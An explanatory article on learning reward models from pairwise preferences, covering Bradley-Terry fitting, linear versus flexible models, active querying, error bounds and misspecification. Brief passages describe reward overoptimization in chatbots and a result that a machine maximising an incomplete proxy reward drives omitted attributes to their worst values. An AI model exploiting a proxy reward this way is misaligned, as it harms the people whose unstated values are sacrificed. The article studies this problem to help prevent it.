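# Structured and unstructured reward models: the trade-off between inflexibility and data inefficiency in learning from preferences

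## What is a reward model, and what makes one structured?

A reward model is an estimate, learned from data, of how much a person or group wants each of a range of options, such as ways for a robot arm to hit a golf ball or answers a chatbot could give to a question. It estimates a reward function, a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the person or group prefers. Engineers want these numbers because a machine can then search for behaviour that scores well. Writing the rule by hand is hard. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) points out that people also struggle to demonstrate good behaviour on a robot with many joints, or to put a number on a demonstration they have watched. It is easier to say which of two behaviours is better, and each such answer is called a comparison.

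Chatbot developers usually rely on comparisons too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how annotators choose between pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, then train the chatbot further to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

A comparison provides at most one bit of information, so much of a reward model's form has to come from another source. The designer can specify the form in advance, for example as a weighted sum of four measured quantities, and then a modest number of comparisons will determine the weights. But the sum will misrepresent anyone whose preferences have a different form, no matter how many comparisons they answer. A model that can take almost any form avoids this problem but typically needs many more comparisons.

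### Options and their features

For a robot or a car, an option is a trajectory, meaning a starting position and the sequence of actions that follows. A feature is a measured property of an option that the reward may depend on. Bıyık and colleagues' examples from driving are average speed and minimum distance to the closest car. For features that build up over time, *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, adds up the values at each time step to get the features of the whole trajectory. A chatbot's answer can have named features, such as its length. It also has an embedding, the vector of numbers that a trained neural network uses to represent it. Liu and colleagues list embedding sizes from 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3.

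A reward model can do without features and give each option its own score. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model, the ancestor of most current methods, worked this way, and the approach still suits league tables. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite a public arena that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. In reward modelling for chatbots, however, a given answer typically appears in only one comparison, and the aim is to score answers that nobody has judged yet. Features make this possible because they let the model use judgements about one option to score similar ones.

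### From comparisons to a reward

People do not always choose the option with the higher reward, so a model needs a rule that turns rewards into choice probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model, in its modern form, makes the probability depend on the difference in reward through the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a large difference gives a probability close to 0 or 1. The probit model, which Bıyık and colleagues use, replaces the logistic function with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution:

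P(A preferred to B) = Φ([R(A) − R(B)] / (√2 σ))

Here σ sets how noisy the person's choices are. Sun and colleagues derive both formulas from a model of an annotator who judges each option with some private bias and picks the one that seems better. The result is Bradley-Terry if the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, and probit if it follows a normal distribution. The two curves have similar shapes, and Sun and colleagues attribute the use of the logistic one to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

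Take two invented car trajectories. Car A averages 30 metres per second and comes within 4 metres of another car. Car B averages 25 and never comes closer than 10. Suppose a passenger's reward is 0.2 for each metre per second of speed plus 0.3 for each metre of distance:

R(A) = 0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.2

R(B) = 0.2 × 25 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.0

The difference is 0.8 in favour of B. Under Bradley-Terry the passenger picks B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), about 69%. The probit model with σ = 1 gives about 71%.

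Learning reverses this calculation. The designer knows the features and the answers, and looks for the weights that make the answers most probable. These are the weights that maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum over all comparisons of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. If the passenger picks B, the weights above gave that answer a probability of 0.69, so it contributes −0.37. Another pair of weights, 0.2 for speed and 0.1 for distance, would have given B a probability of only 0.40, which contributes −0.91, so the answer supports the first pair. The sum depends only on the differences in features (here, 5 metres per second less speed and 6 metres more distance). As Liu and colleagues note, fitting a linear reward under Bradley-Terry therefore amounts to ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

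Because choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward, no number of comparisons can detect a constant added to every reward. If we add 100 to both rewards, they become 107.2 and 108.0, but the difference is still 0.8 and the passenger still picks B 69% of the time. The constant doesn't matter for finding the best option, because it doesn't change the ranking, and researchers fix it by convention. Bıyık and colleagues, for example, set the reward to zero at one arbitrary point. With chatbots, if annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, the rewards for each prompt could include a different constant. The comparisons then can't determine whether an answer that scores 5 on one question is better than an answer that scores 4 on another.

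### From weighted sums to neural networks

So far the reward has been linear, a weighted sum of features. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) notes that once the features are given, learning the reward is equivalent to learning the weights. Other model classes leave more of the reward function to be learned.

| Reward model | What the designer sets by hand | What the comparisons determine |
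|---|---|---|
| Linear | The features | One weight per feature |
| Linear with interaction terms | The features, and which products of features to include | One weight per feature and per product |
| Tree | The features, and a limit on the size of the tree | Where the tree splits, and the reward in each resulting region |
| Gaussian process | The features, and a formula for the similarity of two options | The reward at the options in the data and, through similarity, everywhere else |
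| Neural network | The input, and the number and width of the layers | Every weight in the network |

An interaction term lets one feature change the importance of another. With a term for speed times distance, a gap of 4 metres can matter more at 30 metres per second than at 10. Each interaction term adds a weight, and ten features have 45 pairwise products. A tree instead uses a series of yes-or-no questions (is the closest car within 5 metres? if not, is the speed above 27?) to divide the options into regions, and gives each region its own reward. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) fits such trees to pairwise preferences.

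A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs are expected to have similar values. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly this expected similarity fades as two options' features move apart. Comparisons shift the distribution towards functions that fit the answers. Statisticians call the model nonparametric because it has no fixed, finite set of parameters, such as a list of weights, and can grow more complex as data arrive. Bıyık and colleagues' calculation tracks the reward at 2N trajectories after N comparisons.

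"Linear" here means linear in the features, which is a weaker restriction than it sounds. Suppose a passenger's reward is highest at 28 metres per second and falls by 0.05 times the square of any departure from that speed. This reward rises and then falls as speed increases, which a single weight on speed can't produce. But multiplied out, it is 2.8 times speed, minus 0.05 times speed squared, minus a constant that drops out of every comparison. The reward is therefore linear if the model has speed squared as a second feature. Bıyık and colleagues make a similar point with a robot that plays a variant of mini-golf with eight targets. A linear reward could express any ranking of the targets if its features included the distance to each one, whereas a nonlinear reward would need only the speed and angle of the shot. A linear model's strength therefore depends heavily on who chose the features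 and how well.

Neural networks are hard to classify as parametric or nonparametric. A network has a finite number of weights, so it is literally parametric, but a large enough network can approximate almost any smooth function, and nobody fixes its size permanently. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, let the network's depth increase with the number of comparisons and describe their setting as fully nonparametric. Sun and colleagues likewise treat a network reward model as a form of nonparametric logistic regression. The usual language-model design, which puts a single scoring layer on top of a pretrained network, can fall on either side. If training changes only that layer, the result is a linear reward with a few thousand features that no human picked. If training changes the whole network, as Liu and colleagues say is common,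 the features change too.

Structure is a matter of degree, and some reward models combine structured and flexible parts. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) adds a small neural network, trained on the comparisons, as an extra feature in a weighted sum of hand-coded driving features. A designer can also constrain a model without changing its class. The standard method, described in Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, is to penalize large parameter values. This pulls the values towards zero and is equivalent to assuming in advance that they are probably small. Even flexible models have some structure. The Gaussian process of Bıyık and colleagues uses a small set of chosen features, and if the passenger cares about sudden braking but no feature measures it, no function of speed and distance can capture that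 preference.

### Assumptions about how people choose

The restrictions above all concern what people value. Bradley-Terry and probit instead restrict how people's values lead to choices, and a designer can tighten either kind of restriction while loosening the other. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) keeps the reward linear and fits it under two different choice rules. If answers are free of noise, it uses a linear program to search for weights that agree with all of them; if they are noisy, it uses Bradley-Terry. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) keeps the same flexible reward model and varies the choice rule, for example to allow for people who cannot tell two nearly equal options apart.

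A flexible reward does not make up for a wrong choice rule. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time, any reward function that gets the first two right must put A above C, and so gets the third wrong. When the three pairs come up equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, however large the network. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves more generally that when choices do not fit Bradley-Terry, the fit converges on the closest pattern that does, where closeness depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Two teams could therefore ask the same people about different pairs and end up with different rewards.

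Milder errors in the choice rule also matter. Some models give each annotator a consistency parameter β that multiplies the reward difference. In the car example, β = 2 raises the probability of picking B from 69% to 83%. Doubling both weights has the same effect, so one annotator's comparisons can't show whether they have strong preferences or choose consistently. Liu and colleagues add that a single β per annotator is restrictive, since the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, leaves the curve from reward to choice unspecified because a wrong curve can bias the inferred rewards. Most researchers working on structured and unstructured reward models take the choice rule for granted and debate only the reward.

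### Approximation error and estimation error

Even if the choice rule is right, a fitted reward model can still be wrong for two reasons. The model class may not contain the true reward function, which causes approximation error that remains even with unlimited data. There may also be too few comparisons to identify the best model in the class, which causes estimation error that shrinks as data grow.

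Luo and colleagues write this as an inequality. Let L(r) be the average log-likelihood that a reward function r would achieve on an endless supply of fresh comparisons, and let L̂(r) be its average on the comparisons in hand. With r* for the true reward and r̂ for the fitted one:

L(r*) − L(r̂) ≤ 2 × max |L(r) − L̂(r)| + min [L(r*) − L(r)]

The maximum and the minimum are both taken over all the reward functions in the class. The last term is the approximation error, the shortfall of the best function in the class. The term before it is an upper bound on the estimation error. Fitting picks the function that looks best on the sample, but that function may look better than it is, and the best function in the class may look worse than it is. Each of these errors can be as large as the biggest gap between L and L̂, so the bound has a factor of two.

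The passenger who likes 28 metres per second illustrates the approximation term. Suppose the only questions are 28 against 22 and 28 against 34, in equal numbers, and the passenger picks 28 about 86% of the time in both. A reward linear in speed can favour higher or lower speeds but not a middle one, so its best weight is zero and it predicts 50% for every question. This lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.28 per comparison, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce the loss. Adding a speed-squared term removes it but leaves one more weight to estimate.

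Enlarging the class, from linear rewards to linear rewards with interaction terms and on to large networks that contain both, can only lower the minimum, since the old functions are all still available. But it can also only raise the maximum, because the sample can be wrong about more functions, and it takes more comparisons to bring the maximum back down. This is the statistical form of the trade-off, though it concerns an upper bound on error, and a flexible model may do better in practice than the bound suggests.

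The names for the two sides of the trade-off, "inflexibility" and "data-inefficiency", come from Bıyık and colleagues, who wrote that their method tackles both. They were referring to earlier ways of learning rewards from demonstrations, some of which required a reward linear in predefined features, while others assumed less structure and needed enormous amounts of data. Inflexibility corresponds to approximation error, and data-inefficiency to an estimation error that falls too slowly for the number of questions a person is willing to answer.

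## Why can a linear reward be learned from a few dozen comparisons?

Under a linear reward, we learn something about every option from a comparison of just two. When a passenger picks one car trajectory over another, the choice reveals something about how they trade speed against distance, and that same trade-off determines the reward of every trajectory they haven't seen. If the options had nothing in common, there would be no shared trade-off to learn, and sorting a thousand of them would take at least 8,530 yes-or-no answers because they have 1000! possible orders.

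### Each answer cuts the space of weights

Car A from the earlier example is 5 metres per second faster than car B and comes 6 metres closer to other traffic. The reward of A minus the reward of B is therefore 5 times the speed weight minus 6 times the distance weight. If the passenger never makes mistakes and picks B, this difference is negative, so the distance weight is more than five sixths of the speed weight.

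On a graph with one weight on each axis, the weights that make A and B tie form a straight line through the origin. The answer rules out every pair of weights on one side of that line. With three features the line becomes a plane, and with more features, the higher-dimensional equivalent. Each answer leaves a half-space of possible weights, and several answers together leave the overlap of their half-spaces. The plane is always perpendicular to the difference between the two options' features, so the choice of options to compare determines where the plane lies.

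All the planes pass through the origin because doubling every weight doesn't change any error-free answer. We can therefore learn only the direction of the weights from such answers, and with two features that direction is a single angle. Before any questions, the angle could be anywhere in a 360-degree range. If each answer halves the remaining range, one answer leaves 180 degrees, two leave 90, and ten leave about 0.35.

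Random questions narrow the range of possible directions far more slowly than questions that bisect it. If the cutting lines fall at random angles, n answers leave a range of 360/(n + 1) degrees on average. Ten random questions leave about 33 degrees, and it takes 1,023 random questions to match ten that bisect.

A counting argument covers the case of more features. Only the ratios between weights matter, so one weight can be fixed as the unit. If four others remain and each must be found to one part in 100 of its range, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, possible combinations. If every answer is correct and rules out half of the remaining combinations, 27 answers are enough, because 4 × log₂(100) is about 26.6. No method can guarantee success with 26, because 26 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only about 67 million cases. The number of answers needed grows in proportion to the number of weights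 but only with the logarithm of the precision, so making all four weights ten times more precise takes about 13 more answers.

### What noise and imperfect questions add

Real questions rarely split the remaining possibilities exactly in half, because the robot or car can only produce certain trajectories. But a question that splits them 75 to 25 still yields 0.81 bits on average, which raises the number of answers needed only from 27 to about 33.

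Mistakes cost more. If the person gives the right answer with probability p, a bisecting question yields this many bits:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At 90% accuracy, each answer carries 0.53 bits, and learning the four weights takes about 50 answers. At 70%, close to the passenger's 69% in the car example, each answer carries 0.12 bits, and learning them takes about 224. The estimate of "a few dozen" therefore assumes that people can answer the questions fairly reliably.

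Because a noisy answer can't completely rule out any weight vector, the learning program keeps a probability distribution over weight vectors. After each answer, it multiplies each vector's probability by the answer's probability under that vector. In the car example, the probability of picking B was 0.69 with weights of 0.2 and 0.3, and 0.40 with weights of 0.2 and 0.1. If the two vectors were equally likely before the passenger picked B, their probabilities are now 63% and 37%.

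Another problem with halving the possibilities is that the questions can become too hard to answer. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that needs to learn how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. The question that splits this range is whether the passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1, and no passenger can tell the difference. More generally, as the plausible weights get closer to the true ones, any question that still divides them offers two options of nearly equal reward. The answers become nearly random, so the possibilities can't keep halving as quickly as they would with noiseless answers.

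### Choosing the next question

Active querying means choosing each comparison based on the answers so far. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so the usual methods are greedy. They select the best single question, use the answer to update the distribution over weights, and repeat.

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues proposed an influential version called volume removal and tested it in simulated driving. The program samples weight vectors from the current distribution. For each candidate pair of trajectories, it calculates how likely the person is to pick the first one under each sampled vector, then averages these probabilities to get p. If the person picks the first, the update removes 1 − p of the total probability (before rescaling), and if they pick the second, it removes p. The expected amount removed is therefore 2p(1 − p). The program shows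 the person the pair for which this amount is largest.

Volume removal works well when answers are free of noise, because each answer then removes the volume of weights on the wrong side of the plane. With noisy answers it has a serious flaw, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions*. The expression 2p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, and p is exactly one half when both options are the same trajectory, so a question that can't teach anything counts as optimal. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice because the best question is hard to find, and the search tends to get stuck on other, more useful ones.

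Their replacement maximises the information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights:

information gain = H(answer) − average over weights of H(answer given the weights)

H is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the current distribution leaves the answer uncertain. The second is high when a person would hesitate even if we knew their weights exactly. A good question has a high first term and a low second one, so its answer is hard for us to predict but easy for the person to give. The table shows both criteria for four invented questions.

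| Question | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The same trajectory twice | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half the weight vectors give the first option 80%, half give it 20% | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Half give the first option 100%, half give it 0% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 60% of them give the first option 100%, the rest give it 0% | 0.48 | 0.97 |

Volume removal can't distinguish between the first three questions, and it ranks the useless first one above the excellent fourth. The two criteria take about the same amount of computation.

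If the questions come from a finite set and sampling error is ignored, greedy selection by information gain is also guaranteed to obtain a fraction 1 − ε of the information that the best possible sequence would reveal, if it can ask log(1/ε) times as many questions. Obtaining 95% of the information takes about three times as many questions.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria, information gain and volume removal, on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car driving near another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches around obstacles. For each task, they drew 100 true weight vectors at random, simulated the answers, and chose questions from a pool of 500,000. They measured success by the cosine of the angle between the true weights and weights sampled from the learned distribution. Information gain learned faster on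 all four tasks. It also learned faster when simulated users could answer "about equal", an option that stops identical trajectories from being optimal under volume removal.

They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, mixed in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). At the end of the driving and tossing sessions, participants compared trajectories optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

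So 15 answers were enough to produce a difference that people noticed. This shows that one criterion beats the other, but not that either reward was accurate. Neither experiment tests whether people's rewards are linear. The simulated users had linear rewards and followed the choice rule that the learner assumed. The human participants first ranked the features, described in plain language, to make their answers more consistent, and this may have led them to judge trajectories feature by feature.

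Two additions can reduce the number of questions further. The first is to subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example for the time it takes to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* proves that the program should then stop exactly when every remaining question scores below zero. The second is to start with demonstrations, which are imprecise but each convey more than a single comparison can. In their 2021 article, Bıyık and colleagues first ask the person to demonstrate the task, use the demonstrations to form a rough distribution over the weights, and then refine it with comparisons.

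### How fast the error falls

The counting argument gives a minimum for ideal questions. Developers of chatbots usually work with comparisons that somebody has already collected, and for that case Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a guarantee for the standard method, maximum likelihood. Let w* be the true weights, ŵ the fitted ones, d the number of features, n the number of comparisons, and xᵢ the difference in features between the two options in comparison i. If the comparisons vary in every direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

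√( average of [(ŵ − w*) · xᵢ]² ) ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) )

The left side is the error in the data-covariance norm, which is the typical error in the predicted reward difference over the pairs in the data. C is an unspecified constant, so the result shows how the error scales but not how many comparisons are needed. Apart from the δ term, the error is of order √(d/n). For the same error, twice as many features require twice as many comparisons, and halving the error requires four times as many. In the noiseless case, one more good answer would halve the error.

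The factor γ makes the bound worse when rewards are large:

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB))

Here L is the largest possible length of a feature vector and B the largest possible length of the weight vector, so LB limits the size of any reward. If LB is 1, γ is about 0.2. If LB is 5, γ is about 0.007 and the bound on the error is 30 times larger, so reaching the same bound takes roughly 875 times as many comparisons. More comparisons are needed because a large difference in reward makes the answer nearly certain. If one option wins 99.9% of the time, a hundred answers will probably all agree, and they would probably also agree if the difference were twice as large. This is a worst case, since most pairs in a dataset may be much closer in reward than the limit allows.

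### A small average error can still give a bad policy

The guarantee covers the average error on pairs like those in the data. But people fit a reward model to find a good policy (a rule for choosing what to do), and the search for one may lead well outside the data.

Suppose that 999 of 1,000 comparisons involve cars that differ only in speed, and in the remaining one the cars differ only by one metre in their distance from traffic. The fitted speed weight is exactly right, but the distance weight is 0.8 when it should be 0.3. The root-mean-square error over the data is only 0.5/√1000, or about 0.016. But if a new trajectory stays 6 metres further from traffic, the model overestimates its reward by 3 points. A search for high-scoring trajectories tends to find ones whose rewards the model overestimates.

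Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options and prove that the policy maximising the fitted reward earns at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best policy, for any number of comparisons above one. They link this result to overoptimization, in which training a chatbot against a reward model at first makes its responses better by people's standards and then makes them worse.

Their remedy is a pessimistic estimator. It keeps every weight vector within the error bound of the fitted one and gives each policy the lowest value that any of these vectors assigns to it. This amounts to subtracting a penalty from the policy's estimated value, and the penalty is large if the comparisons provide little information about the features the policy would produce. Suppose one policy has an estimated value of 9 and a penalty of 3, and another has a value of 8 and a penalty of 0.2. Plain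 maximum likelihood picks the first policy, but the pessimistic estimator picks the second, because the values after the penalty are 6 and 7.8.

In the four-option problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n. In general, it is at most of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that measures how well the data cover the features of the best policy. The data can be thin elsewhere, because the penalty keeps the search away from those regions. But if the comparisons don't cover the best policy's features, the factor is large and pessimism helps little. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

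Their analysis suggests another way to choose questions, which is to compare the two options whose feature difference past comparisons cover least well. Both this rule and the penalty use a formula for uncertainty that a linear model provides directly. The exact pessimistic method may not be practical for neural networks, and developers use substitutes, such as penalising a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour.

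### When only a few features matter

The √(d/n) rate is a problem when there are many features, and language model embeddings have thousands. The rate improves if most of the weights are zero. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) gives the example of someone choosing a smartphone, who may care mainly about price, camera quality and interface design, and hardly at all about where the factory is.

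They study the square of the same error, which is of order d/n for an ordinary linear reward. If only k of the d features matter, the best achievable rate becomes:

k log(d/k) / n

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log(d/k) is about 46, so the rate improves by a factor of about 22, ignoring constants. The logarithm comes from not knowing which features matter. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000, so identifying the right 10 takes about 78 bits.

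Reaching this rate exactly requires fitting a separate model to each of those sets, which is computationally infeasible. The practical alternative is an ℓ₁ penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values from the log-likelihood and pushes many weights to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues show that the resulting estimate has squared error of order √(k log d / n) in general, and k log d / n under an extra condition on how the features vary in the data. The second bound is nearly optimal and shrinks much faster as comparisons accumulate.

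They also report that methods using sparsity needed fewer comparisons and predicted better on synthetic data and on data for training language models. But sparsity is easier to defend as an assumption for named features than for embeddings. There is no obvious reason for a network to store price in one coordinate, and if it spreads price over a thousand, the reward function of a person who cares only about price has a thousand nonzero weights.

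### Linearity as a convenience

Researchers often assume a linear reward because it makes their methods work, without claiming that people's preferences are linear. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues list a simple reward structure and active querying as ways to save data on physical robots. Two papers from 2026 make similar choices, one to help with its questions and the other with its proofs.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* assumes a linear reward in its method, EARS, "to enable its active learning procedures". When answers are free of noise, each one restricts the weights to a half-space, and EARS considers all the weight vectors that agree with every answer so far. For each candidate pair, it finds the smallest and largest reward difference these vectors give. If the two values have the same sign, the answer is already known and asking would add no information.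 If the signs differ, EARS scores the pair by the gap between the two values. Each value is the solution of a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, but this would not hold if the reward were a neural network.

Linearity also lets EARS collect comparisons of trajectories that nobody has produced. A linear reward depends only on a trajectory's total for each feature, so EARS can generate made-up combinations of totals, such as numbers of critical disease cases and weeks of lockdown, and collect comparisons between them. When answers are noisy, EARS instead selects pairs for which the reward models in an ensemble give conflicting predictions, a technique that does not need linearity.

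In tests on pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, EARS needed substantially fewer comparisons than a neural network reward model trained on real trajectories. The two methods differed in more than linearity, since EARS chose its questions while the network received random pairs. The answers for EARS also came from a version of the true reward expressed in EARS's own features, which the researchers fitted to the same 500 trajectories they later used for evaluation. The main results used 1,000 noiseless or 2,000 noisy simulated comparisons, far more than the few dozen questions a person might answer.

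Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, use a linear reward to make a proof tractable. They consider a system that can't observe everything relevant to the reward, such as a chatbot that must infer a user's goals from text. The system has to estimate the features, so errors in its inferences about the user lead to errors in the features. Because the reward is linear, the fitting loss is convex, and the researchers can calculate how far a given error in the features shifts the fitted weights.

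Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on the error in the weights has three parts. The first is √(d/n) divided by a version of γ that shrinks exponentially as trajectories get longer. The second comes from errors in the model of the user, and the third from a term that keeps the calculation stable. Extra comparisons directly reduce only the first part of the bound. They describe linear rewards as "a tractable baseline" and note that a nonlinear reward would add a fourth part, for the approximation error of the linear class.

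## What goes wrong when the true reward is not linear in the chosen features?

If a passenger's reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, maximum likelihood still produces weights, and they still converge as comparisons accumulate. The problem is therefore not obvious during fitting. But the resulting reward is not the passenger's, and the option that scores highest under it can be a bad one.

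### What the fit converges to

Suppose people choose A over B with probability p, and a reward model predicts q. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose people prefer the first option in a pair with probability p, and the model predicts probability q. The KL divergence from p to q is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. As the number of comparisons grows, the pair's average contribution to the log-likelihood approaches p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which equals minus the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on p. The weights don't affect that term, so the weights that maximise the likelihood also minimise the average KL divergence across pairs. If the model class can match the true probabilities, the minimum is zero. Otherwise, the fit converges to the member of the class with the smallest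 average divergence, and more comparisons only help estimate that member more precisely.

In an example simple enough to solve exactly, a car's speed v ranges from 0 to 1, and the passenger's true reward is −(v − 0.7)². The reward model's only feature is v. The passenger compares pairs of speeds, each drawn uniformly from that range, and never makes a mistake.

The passenger prefers the speed closer to 0.7, so they pick the faster of two speeds u and v when u + v is below 1.4. All possible pairs form a unit square, and the pairs that add up to more than 1.4 form a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length 0.6 and an area of 0.6²/2 = 0.18. The rule "faster is better" therefore correctly predicts the other 82% of the answers.

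A reward that is linear in the speed v has a single weight, and any positive weight gives higher speeds higher scores. The likelihood is highest at a weight of about 5.2. The fitted weight typically differs from this by about 1 with 100 comparisons and by about 0.1 with 10,000. In both cases the model gives its highest score to v = 1, which has a true reward of −0.09, while a speed of 0.5 has a true reward of −0.04. Every speed between 0.4 and 1 has a higher true reward than v = 1, so a speed picked at random does better 60% of the time.

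The rule is 82% accurate, but its errors all involve speeds above 0.7. It is wrong about every pair in which both speeds exceed 0.7, and a search for the highest score ends in that range. The fit also models a perfectly consistent passenger as a noisy one. It gives a probability of 83% to the passenger preferring a speed of 1 to a speed of 0.7, which the passenger never does.

### The answer depends on the questions

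Pairs that appear more often in the data count more toward the average KL divergence, so the learned weights depend on which questions are asked. The table shows what happens when the same passenger compares speeds from a narrower range and a car then chooses from the full range.

| Speeds in the comparisons | How often the passenger picks the faster | Sign of the fitted weight | Speed the model scores highest | Its true reward |
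|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.7 | 100% | Positive | 1 | −0.09 |
| 0 to 1 | 82% | Positive | 1 | −0.09 |
| 0.4 to 1 | 50% | Zero | None | – |
| 0.5 to 1 | 32% | Negative | 0 | −0.49 |

In the first row, the model predicts every answer correctly but still recommends the wrong speed. In the last row, comparisons centred near the passenger's favourite speed lead the model to recommend a speed of zero.

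A more flexible reward doesn't always remove this dependence. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three items, A, B and C, each with its own score that doesn't depend on features. A is truly best and C worst, but people pay more attention to some pairs than to others. The majority correctly prefers A to B and A to C by a small margin, and B to C by a margin five times as large (in log-odds). If the three pairs appear equally often and the margins are small, the Bradley-Terry fit still puts B first, because B's large win over C counts for more than its narrow loss to A. With the same margins, A comes first if people compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

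This kind of misfit can be small in practice. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots and rejected, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that one score per chatbot explains them. But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. The votes pool many people and prompts, so uneven attention is only one possible cause of the misfit.

### Why a linear reward goes to extremes

The car's choice of top speed follows from a general property of linear rewards. Suppose an option's features x lie between those of two other options, y and z, so that x = ty + (1 − t)z for some t between 0 and 1. Then for any weights w:

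w · x = t(w · y) + (1 − t)(w · z)

The reward of x is an average of the other two rewards, so it can't exceed both. The same holds for averages of more than two options. So if the feasible region of features is closed and bounded, some extreme point (a point that isn't an average of other feasible points) always has the highest reward. With a single feature, the extreme points are the minimum and the maximum. If the mini-golf robot's only features are shot speed and angle, no weights make a target strictly inside the range of shots the only one with the highest reward.

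A linear reward restricts whole rankings as well as the top choice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) places three options at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. There are six ways to rank them, but a nonzero linear reward can produce only two, 0-1-2 and 2-1-0.

Maximizing a linear reward can still produce a compromise between features if the feasible region has a curved edge. Suppose a car can achieve any nonnegative speed s and distance g with s² + g² ≤ 1. With weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.8 on distance, the best option is s = 0.6 and g = 0.8, which is an extreme point of the region even though neither feature is at its maximum. This compromise comes from the car's physical limits, and a linear reward still cannot represent the preferences of someone who wants to stay well inside them.

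This also explains why adding v² as a feature fixes the first example, as speed squared did for the passenger who liked 28 metres per second. The true reward is then 1.4v − v², apart from a constant. The possible values of (v, v²) lie on a parabola, and every point on a parabola is an extreme point of the region it encloses. Each speed is therefore the best for some choice of weights, and the ratio of the true weights puts the peak at 0.7. If we know that the reward rises to a single peak, with equal penalties on both sides, we can tell from each error-free answer whether the peak is above or below the midpoint of the two speeds. Seven well-chosen questions are then enough to locate it to within 1/128 of the range.

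### What the repair costs with more features

With one feature, we had to add one term. With several, the designer often doesn't know which curves or interactions matter, and adding all of them gets expensive. A model with d features has d squares and d(d − 1)/2 products of two different features. If we include every product of up to k features, with repeats allowed, the number of weights is:

(d + k)! / (d! k!) − 1

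| Features | Weighted sum | With squares and pairwise products | With products of up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 55 |
| 10 | 10 | 65 | 285 |
| 20 | 20 | 230 | 1,770 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,150 | 176,850 |

Under the √(d/n) rate from Zhu and colleagues, where d now counts every weight, a model with ten features needs about 6.5 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy once it includes all their squares and pairwise products. With products of up to three features, it needs 28.5 times as many. These figures ignore any change in the constants. An ℓ₁ penalty reduces the number of comparisons needed if most of the added weights are really zero. A designer who can guess the right terms needs even fewer, as in the passenger example, where v² was the only extra term required.

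### When the reward omits something people value

Extra terms don't help when a feature such as sudden braking is missing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a machine optimises a reward that leaves out some things a person cares about.

In their model, the world has L attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them. A constraint makes the attributes compete for resources. The machine receives a proxy reward that depends on fewer than L attributes, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy reward is as high as possible. If the world settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise an included one, which would increase the proxy reward.

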